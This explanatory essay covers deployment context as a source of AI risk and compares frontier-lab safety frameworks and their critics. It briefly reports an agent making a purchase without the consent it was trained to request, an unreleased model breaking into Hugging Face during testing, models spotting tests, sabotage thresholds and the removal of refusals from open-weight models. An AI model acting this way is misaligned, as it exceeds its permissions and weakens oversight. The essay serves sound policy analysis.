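# Deployment context as a source of AI risk that capability thresholds do not see

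## Models, deployments and the terms used to describe them

The deployment context of an AI system is what it is used for and the environment it works in. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, compare two jobs an AI system might do for a military. In one, it only scans and transliterates archival documents. In the other, it is in active use in a targeting system. They call only the second deployment "high-stakes", because a malfunction there would probably do severe damage, and because such settings are complex and leave people little time to step in before one failure sets off the next. They add that a malfunction need not be more likely in a high-stakes setting, but its consequences are worse.

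Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and use the results to help decide what protections each model needs. These tests examine the model but don't show whether it will be used in an archive or a targeting system, which for many harms is the fact that matters most. For some harms, where the model is used hardly matters. A model that could walk a beginner through making a biological weapon, for example, would be dangerous in almost any product open to the public.

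The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a deployment environment in nearly the same way as the Apollo group, as the use case plus the technical and institutional context. The two definitions are not fully independent, since Charlotte Stix of the Apollo group also helped write the report. Both come from discussions of loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and neither separately lists how many people use a system or who they are. The deployment context should include those facts too when the concern is everyday harms. For example, an assistant for tax lawyers raises different concerns once a homework app for children runs on it.

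### Models, systems and the organizations behind them

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is a model together with its prompts, tools, filters and interface. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing and web access. The added parts can make the system safer than the model alone, as when a filter blocks a harmful request, or more powerful, as when software lets the model carry out a plan over many steps. A test result for the model may therefore not hold for the system.

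The developer is the organization that trains the model, and the deployer is the organization that puts it to a particular use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often a firm builds a product, such as a customer service chatbot, on another company's model. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more broadly, for any organization that designs, builds or adapts a model or system, which would include the chatbot firm. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes two parties who know different things.

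### From training to a product

Suppose a company trains a model that can do many things, including write good email, and another firm later builds it into an assistant for medical practices.

The developer first collects and cleans text, images and other data, then trains a base model on them for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training on human feedback and selected examples shapes how the model answers. During this time, only the developer knows what data went in, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests. Much of this stays private, partly for legitimate reasons of competition and security. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Nobody at this point knows anything about the medical practices.

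When a developer's staff use a model for their own work before any release, such as for coding or research, that is already a deployment. The developer knows the model and its use more fully at this stage than at any later one. Outsiders may not know that either exists, since leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

At release, the developer usually publishes a model card or system card, which gives basic facts about the model's training, test results and known limits. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets it watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts. Or it can publish the weights for download, and anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it where the developer cannot monitor it.

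The medical software firm buys access through the interface. It writes the instructions that the model receives with every request, connects the model to a mail server and an appointment calendar, and chooses whether the assistant keeps any memory between days. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate a computer's files and programs, treats this step as changing the object of study from a capable model to a system with real tools, sessions, permissions and users. It also claims that configuration can account for a large share of the resulting risk. That claim rests on public descriptions of one product, OpenClaw, used as illustration, not verified evidence, so it is better read as a reasoned judgement than as a measurement.

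The firm knows the practices, their patients and what a misdirected letter would do, but it does not know the training data, and it knows only the test results in the developer's card. The developer may process every request and still not see the patient who opens the letter. It also keeps updating the model after release, so the assistant may change even when the firm has altered nothing. Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing among developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented, and they note that developers and regulators struggle to follow all the uses of a model that has spread across many sectors.

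### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

A capability is something a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources, a definition Stix and colleagues adopt from earlier work. Testers look for capabilities through elicitation, which is testing designed to bring out the most a model can do. If, after many attempts, they get the email model to write a letter that would trick a receptionist into revealing a password, the model has that capability, even if no medical practice ever asks for such a letter. Bengio and colleagues instead tie capabilities to "specific conditions", which is useful because every test score comes from a particular set-up.

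Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, with the usual prompts and safety measures in place. The same model may refuse nearly every request for the password letter. Developers find propensity hard to establish before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so their behavior in a test may not carry over. A model can also depart from its usual tendency. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods or sending email. In a case that Stix and colleagues cite, a user told Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it made the purchase without asking.

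An affordance is a resource or connection through which a system can affect the world, and a permission is an authorization to take a given action through it. For the email model, a mail account is an affordance and authorization to send from it is a permission. Without an account, the model can still write a letter in a chat window, but a person has to copy it out and send it. With an account but no authorization to send, the letter stays in the drafts folder. Authorization to send has no effect without an account, and Stix and colleagues make the same point about a system with permission to post on a social media site that it cannot reach. A system needs both to send the letter by itself, in which case the doctor may learn of a mistake from the patient. The model would get the same score on a test of letter writing in all of these cases, because the model itself is identical.

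The Operator case also bears on permissions. A rule that exists only in a model's training or instructions depends on the model's propensity to follow it. If the mail server rejects every message that a person has not approved, the rule holds whatever the model's propensities. Who sets such a rule also matters. Stix and colleagues describe permissions as something that developers enable, but in the medical example the software firm or a single doctor would grant them, probably long after the developer had finished its tests.

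The Apollo group calls capability and propensity "intrinsic" factors, and deployment context, affordances and permissions "extrinsic" factors. Its general advice is to give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires.

### What a safety framework is

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which safeguards must be in place if tests show that a model has a given ability. The preset level of ability is a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests found this ability, the developer would strengthen its security, put controls on deployment and monitor use in real time. It would then commonly examine the residual risk, which is the risk left once safeguards are in place, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument,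 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Several applied heightened safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, though Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context. A trigger is a condition that creates a duty to assess, restrict or protect. A capability threshold is one kind of trigger, and a change in how people use a model could be another.

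### Risk as a sum over scenarios

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Since a system can go wrong in many ways, a simple way to combine the two is to list the scenarios, multiply within each one and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \times h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that scenario $i$ happens over some period and $h_i$ is the harm if it does. Splitting the probability into steps shows where the model and the deployment come in:

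$$p_i = a_i \times b_i \times f_i$$

| Term | Meaning | In the email assistant | What mainly fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_i$ | Chance that the occasion arises | Two patients have nearly the same name | The deployment |
| $b_i$ | Chance that the system then does the harmful thing | It picks the wrong patient | The model, through capability and propensity |
| $f_i$ | Chance that nothing stops the harm in time | Nobody reads the letter before it goes out | The deployment, through permissions, filters and oversight |
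| $h_i$ | Severity of the harm | A stranger reads a test result, or only an appointment time | The deployment |

Some invented figures show how much the deployment's terms can change the total. Suppose the archive system misreads one document in a thousand and the targeting system misreads one image in a thousand, so that $b_i$ is the same for both. Nobody checks the archive system's output, and each error later takes up ten minutes of an archivist's time. An officer checks every image in the targeting system and catches nine errors in ten, but each error that gets through kills five people. On average, the archive system's errors take up ten minutes of work per thousand documents, while the targeting system's errors kill one person per two thousand images, despite the officer's checks.

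The same product also explains why developers test for capabilities. If a model cannot do the harmful thing under any conditions, $b_i$ is zero, and so is that scenario's share of the risk in every deployment, including those nobody has thought of yet. Facts about a single deployment cannot support so broad a conclusion. The argument is strongest for harms that require a rare ability but no special access, such as expert help with a weapon, which a malicious user could get through a chat window. It is weak for the misdirected medical letter, because any model good enough to sell as an email assistant can send a letter to the wrong person, so a capability threshold would be crossed either by every model or by none.

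The division in the table is a simplification. Stix and colleagues observe that how near a system comes to the limit of its capabilities depends partly on its affordances, so $b_i$ also depends partly on the deployment. In weapons scenarios, severity depends on how much the model can teach, so $h_i$ depends partly on the model. Greater ability can also lower the risk, since a more capable model may confuse fewer patients. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly lists factors that give an AI system effective power, including cognitive ability, autonomy, resource access, delegated authority, and the surrounding institutions and controls, without assuming that more of any one factor means more risk.

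No one can yet fill in the numbers in this sum for the harms that worry developers most. Systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms are scarce, and the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The sum is therefore more useful for tracking what an assessment has left out than for calculating a total. A capability test provides evidence about one term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Laws and frameworks also tend to count only scenarios above some level of severity. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, concerns events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A sum limited to such events leaves out letters sent to the wrong patient, however often this happens.

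Several features of a deployment affect the terms that a capability test does not determine. Permissions determine whether a person has a chance to stop an error before it takes effect. Scale increases the number of occasions for error, and at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Combining a model with tools or other AI agents adds scenarios that a test of the model alone does not contain. Users differ in how badly an output can hurt them and how likely they are to notice that it is wrong. Infrastructure mainly affects severity. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Two of these take place in critical infrastructure, one a large-scale power outage and the other catastrophic failures across several critical sectors.

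## How a capability threshold set at release leads to a deployment decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) take roughly the same steps from a capability threshold to a release decision. The company chooses a threat, defines the ability the threat requires, tests the model for that ability and compares the result with the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges the residual risk before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) covers similar threats but no longer ties its main assessment to individual releases.

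Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The announcement came after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and after a forthcoming model called Astra appeared to be near the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, from September, it still judged the model by the existing thresholds, so this section describes version 2.

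### Choosing the threats

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of its criteria. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. One criterion is that the harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not list the deployment harms that fail these criteria, but examples are easy to find.

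| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A contextual harm that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm | A failure that comes from one customer's unusual mix of tools, which nobody could have traced beforehand |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for the harm | Bad advice that hurts mainly users who are already in distress |
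| Severe | Harm on the scale of the definition above | Test results sent to the wrong patient |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker | A wrong drug dose that a tired clerk could also have entered |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | A loan-screening tool that turns down good applicants until the bank notices and corrects it |

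The severity criterion removes most everyday harms, but the other criteria can remove very large ones. Suppose a utility gives a model of ordinary ability permission to switch circuits, and the model's mistake causes a power cut that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The damage is severe and immediate, but the danger comes from the permission, so no test of the model's ability would track it closely. Faulty control software could also have caused the same power cut in 2021. The net-new criterion is worded loosely enough that fraud against a million people at once for a few hundred dollars might pass it, even though fraud itself is old.

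OpenAI sets the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other policies for lesser harms. In 2025 it moved persuasion to those policies, saying that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, but it did not name the criterion they fail. It now relies on measures such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations, and argues that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that no societal response could cope with the most extreme persuasive ability described in version 1 of the framework, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. This objection seems right about the extreme case, but it matters less for everyday manipulation, which depends heavily on the audience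 and the product.

Google kept manipulation as one of its four areas, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

### Defining the ability

To set a threshold, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked" levels for weapons and for misalignment, which cover significant but not severe harm. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

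OpenAI's High level for biology concerns a model that gives meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. That help is measured against what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. Developers call this difference uplift, and it depends on the assumed user as well as the model. Google's weapons level likewise concerns the additional expected harm from attackers with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios". That harm depends partly on how many such people have access, but Google sets the access conditions in the scenario instead of taking them from the planned release.

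Some thresholds explicitly include tools. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology if someone can connect it to tools and equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A "tool-augmented" model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems. When OpenAI placed Astra at this level, it specified that the model could do this "with the right tools and access". The classification describes what Astra could do if someone supplied them, so it applies regardless of which tools and access a customer actually gives the model.

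Google's manipulation level comes closer to describing a setting. It covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm reasonably expected to result. But Google selects those contexts for its assessment, and a customer's product may be used in a different one.

### Testing the model

The tests aim to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It adjusts this effort to the access it expects to give. If it plans to publish the weights, for instance, it may train the model further on the dangerous task, since outsiders could do the same. For biological weapons, the tests cover stages from the first idea to the weapon's release, and they check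 whether the model can use relevant tools, such as online ordering of materials.

Google similarly adds software and computing power to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. These additions make the result much more informative than a chat-window test, but Google and OpenAI choose them to fit the threats they track. A test for weapons or cyberattacks would not include a mail account and a list of patients unless an attacker might need them.

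OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a threshold may have been reached. It can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels so that it knows when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

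Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, even with test scores. OpenAI's staff send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. In August, after a few days of tests and consulting expert opinion, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the designation in September after further tests. In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but reported that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

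### Google's rule for models below every threshold

If a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems it "to pose an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment", because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a significant or severe risk scenario. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when a model stays below the preset scores on automated tests.

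A scenario adds almost nothing to the risk sum in any deployment when $b_i$, the chance that the system does the harmful thing, is close to zero. Google sets each level at the minimum ability the harm requires, so a model below every level should have a $b_i$ close to zero throughout $S$, the set of scenarios severe enough for the framework to cover. Google can therefore accept the model without knowing anything about the deployment, which is an advantage because the model will end up in products Google has never heard of.

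The conclusion depends on $S$ containing the scenarios that matter. Google works from the main foreseeable paths and continues to look for new areas of risk, but $S$ can easily miss a path through one customer's systems. In the power-cut example, the model needs no rare ability to switch the wrong circuit. $b_i$ could therefore be substantial while the model remains below every level, and the model would still count as acceptable under the rule.

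The level also has to be the minimum ability the model needs. If another tool supplies part of the required ability, the model itself needs less than the level specifies. Google partly addresses this by testing the model with added tools.

The tests must also not underestimate the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That happened in testing, not under Google's rule, but the same kind of error could occur there. When a company chooses protections based on its estimate of a model's abilities, an estimate that is too low leaves out protections that the model's actual abilities call for.

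Google describes the framework as a complement to practices that address other risks, and does not claim that a model below every level is safe in all respects. Those practices could still catch a badly designed medical product, but the rule itself does not require anyone to examine the product.

### Safeguards and residual risk above a threshold

Once a model reaches a level for misuse, Google's assessment also covers the planned deployment. Google applies security measures against theft of the weights, and deployment measures such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users. It then judges the residual risk, considering how well the safeguards work, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other companies' public models can already do. It also takes into account the "scope of the deployment", because a small private release may pose much less risk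 than a large public one. For a model at a critical level, Google adds a safety case.

The scope of a release can greatly change its risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten million would try once to misuse a model for an attack, and that safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. If 500 million people have access, about 50 will try, and an average of 0.5 attempts will get past the safeguards. If only 500 people have access, the chance that any attempt gets past the safeguards is about one in two million. Vetting those 500 people would lower that chance further.

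Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI aims to evaluate whether severe harm could actually occur "in the context of deployment". It identifies the plausible ways the proposed deployment could lead to that harm, and matches each to a safeguard, a way to measure how well the safeguard works, and a level it must reach. For malicious users, it might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the system lacks the connections or permissions to cause the harm. OpenAI therefore does consider affordances and permissions that the threshold does not specify, as possible safeguards at this stage.

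The Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on these safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different deployment conditions. It also considers the existing risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

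Neither company publishes a numerical limit on residual risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair reading, since the framework calls for a target for each safeguard but leaves the target to be set case by case. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

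Thresholds can still affect development and release. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might have reached this level, and OpenAI later announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

Company executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

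Almost all of this examination of the deployment applies only to models that have crossed a threshold. The two exceptions do little about a model of ordinary ability in a dangerous setting. OpenAI can retest an existing model after a significant change in its deployment conditions, such as publishing the weights, but it is still checking whether the model might cross a threshold. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if it judges the residual risk acceptable. However, its framework does not extend the safeguards for more capable models to a weaker model in a dangerous setting.

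OpenAI may be moving away from this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Access is more prominent here than in the 2025 framework, but it still means mainly what OpenAI allows the model to reach, and the company may know little about what a customer connects to the model later.

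### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's early policies resembled the procedure above. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

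Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit unconditionally to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument about the industry as a whole, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold no longer leads automatically to a fixed set of requirements.

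Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each threat, the report examines the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It also explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's scaling policy, approve the report and decide on any resulting deployment plans. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic does not publish a full report with every release, but it publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

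One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds depends on how a system is used. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Two copies of the same model could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if one helps train the company's next model and the other only answers questions about recipes. OpenAI's and Google's main thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks do not depend on use in this way.

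In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers internal and external use separately, and judges that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use than in internal use. According to the policy, the threshold is expected to apply mostly inside AI companies at first, and later perhaps in government and other high-stakes settings.

The bar for harm is still very high. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, which is probably a narrower category than OpenAI's "severe harm." A hospital could rely heavily on a model and give it access to every patient's record without coming near this threshold, because even a disastrous failure there probably wouldn't raise the risk of a global catastrophe.

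## The argument that safety belongs to the deployment, and the replies

Anthropic's sabotage threshold is an exception among the thresholds described so far because it depends on how people use a system. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that nearly all safety judgements should depend on use, in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They objected to the assumption that a developer can make a model safe, or establish that it is safe, by working on the model alone. They thought this assumption led companies to spend money on attacking their own models before release, and led policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which a model counts as risky.

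### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

The argument begins with the claim that harm depends on context, so asking whether an AI system is safe makes sense only for a particular setting. The main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or web page, perhaps by mentioning an urgent deadline on the reader's current project. A real colleague could send the same words, and the harm is in the file or page that the reader opens.

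The next premise is that a model may lack the information to tell an attacker's request from an honest one. An attacker can ask for only the text of a phishing email and build the harmful page elsewhere, so the request looks like one from a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. A less restrictive rule would refuse some honest users and still help some attackers.

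They infer that defences against misuse should mainly be placed outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. A developer that hosts its own model can also review accounts afterwards. They consider this easier than judging requests one at a time, because a reviewer can look at hundreds of queries together and sometimes at the attack that followed.

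The inference is sound for phishing through a chat window, but it assumes that the model lacks the context, which is less certain now than in 2024. An agent that searches a target's social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the account and hides the traces has most of the context in its own record of the task. A developer could train it to stop, but an attacker could still divide the job among separate accounts, and each piece would look harmless again.

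*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same lack of context and proposes supplying some of it by verifying users, so that only verified people receive answers that could be used for good or harm. Knowing that a user is a security researcher makes it much easier to guess what she will do with the answer, though she may still misuse it. The proposal is high-level and has not been tested. There is anecdotal evidence of the problem it addresses. Two writers for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, tried Anthropic's model Fable for security work after its release in June 2026 and "rapidly hit a wall" because of its restrictions, but their account gives no refusal rate.

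The essay's biology example is weaker than its phishing example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on making pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions involved concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering. They also criticised an early OpenAI study for measuring only a few hours of information-gathering. OpenAI's current tests run from the first idea to the weapon's release, which answers part of that criticism. A developer also need not prevent all help. Refusing the few questions that hardly any honest biologist asks would do little harm to legitimate research, and testers can measure how much useful help the model still gives.

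### The exceptions, and O'Keefe's reply

The essay is mainly about misuse, which its authors take to include cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hostile inputs, and they don't analyse those cases fully. They leave out people's overreliance on models for medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. Within misuse, they admit a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and memorised copyrighted text. They also don't call training or testing models useless.

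They concede more in a footnote than in these exceptions. They had first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model does not know whether the subject consented. Yet they still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if models refused all emails. A safeguard inside the model can therefore be the right choice even when the model lacks the context, depending on how many honest users it turns away and how much harm it stops.

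Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, makes a similar point more generally. He thinks the essay makes some important points and some incorrect ones. He says safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model level, while other interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment. He thinks that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind of intervention are unhelpful.

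The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Keefe asks where to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask what anyone can learn from the model alone. Even though context determines whether an email is phishing, a developer may still find some model-level measure against fraud worthwhile. O'Keefe's position is the better guide for choosing safeguards, though his short statement of it gives no method for doing so. The reasoning about nude images supplies part of a method, since refusals inside the model work best where few people have a legitimate use for the same output.

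### Whether strong testing sets a ceiling

A defender of capability thresholds could accept that context matters but reply that it can only lower the risk. On this view, elicitation finds the most a model can do, and any real deployment adds filters, permissions and supervision, so the risk in use should be no higher than the tests suggest.

This argument has some merit. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the underlying model, this deployment can only label food. But the post also notes that the stakes of the application change the component's risk, as they did for the archive and targeting systems. An app with the same two-answer design could label wild mushrooms as safe or poisonous.

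The risk sum from the first section shows what the ceiling covers. Let $\hat{b}_i$ be the highest chance of the harmful act that testers could bring out in scenario $i$. Since $f_i$, the chance that nothing stops the harm, is at most one, the scenario's contribution to the risk satisfies

$$a_i \times b_i \times f_i \times h_i \le a_i \times \hat{b}_i \times h_i$$

Testing limits only $\hat{b}_i$. The number of occasions for harm ($a_i$) and the severity of the harm ($h_i$), including the number of people each failure hurts, can rise after release while the test result stays the same. The reply succeeds when $\hat{b}_i$ is zero. For any larger value, the upper bound on the risk rises with $a_i$ and $h_i$, which the test does not limit.

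Elicitation also tries to find a model's best performance, but many harms come from its errors. If testers try fifty prompts until the model reads a medical scan correctly, they have not measured how often it misreads scans when a hurried clerk types the request. Best performance is the relevant limit for harms that require success, such as designing a weapon, but where harm comes from error, the deployed system can easily do worse than it did in testing.

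Even for ability, the ceiling found in testing holds only for the tools and methods the testers tried, and OpenAI treats the results of a round of testing as a lower bound. A customer who connects the model to something the testers left out may raise that ceiling.

### The Oxford study of instructions and behaviour

How much a model's surroundings change its behaviour is partly an empirical question. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for alignment, meaning roughly how well a system's behaviour fits what people want from it. The paper describes two hypothetical medical products, built on the same model, that a test of the model alone cannot distinguish. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second makes the model ask about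 the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

They write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ the "scaffolding" around it (instructions, memory, interface and tools) and $C$ the deployment context, including users and oversight. $M$ alone determines $B$ only if $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

The team first audited sixteen benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction with users, and they agreed on 120 of 128 scores. None of the benchmarks measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, such as by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. Only one, a test of agents that use tools, received even partial credit for measuring whether the user can steer how the system reaches its answer. Realistic data does not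 solve this. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of real conversations, but it evaluates single responses, so the coders gave it zero on most of the eight features.

They then ran three models with four sets of instructions on fifteen medical, legal and technical prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the fifteen prompts left out information that a good answer would need. The coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. These are the average scores, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer on those twelve prompts.

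| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for missing facts first | Propose a plan and wait | State confidence, assumptions and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude reached the maximum score in all twelve transcripts under the instructions designed to help users check answers. The same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, but with twelve transcripts in each cell, its differences were not statistically significant and could be chance. A deployer therefore cannot assume that instructions that worked with one model will work with its replacement, and has to test the new model with those instructions.

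The experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It changed only the written instructions and kept the users, tools and oversight roughly constant, so it gives evidence about $S$ but hardly any about $C$. It involved no participants who relied on the answers, and the coders scored only three of the eight features. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a stress test and call for a larger study with participants. They also propose that evidence from one level, such as a model's responses to fixed prompts, should give only an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as a deployment. This seems wrong as a rule about scores, because in their own data Claude did far better with the right instructions than as a plain chatbot. It is still a reasonable caution against claiming more than a test measured.

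The study also concerns alignment claims, not catastrophic capability. Testers applying a weapons threshold don't have to predict how one product will behave, because the threshold depends on the most dangerous result over every $S$ that an attacker could plausibly build. That maximum is much closer to a property of the model, so differences in behaviour between scaffolds don't refute the threshold, but they do make testing harder. If one set of instructions brings out a behaviour fully in Claude and not at all in GPT-4o, testers who reuse a single method on every model may badly underestimate some of them.

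### When the developer publishes the weights

Openly released weights pose a different difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because some of the outside defences they recommend depend on someone being able to monitor how the model is used. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains that a safeguard on such a model has to be in the weights themselves, because a malicious user can discard any software around them, and that the user can then erode the safeguard by training the model further. *The Open-Weight Problem* adds that a downloaded model has no built-in monitoring, and that skilled users can often remove its refusals with moderate effort. The developer therefore cannot enforce any decision after publishing the weights, so the decision to publish has to account for every use that anyone may later find.

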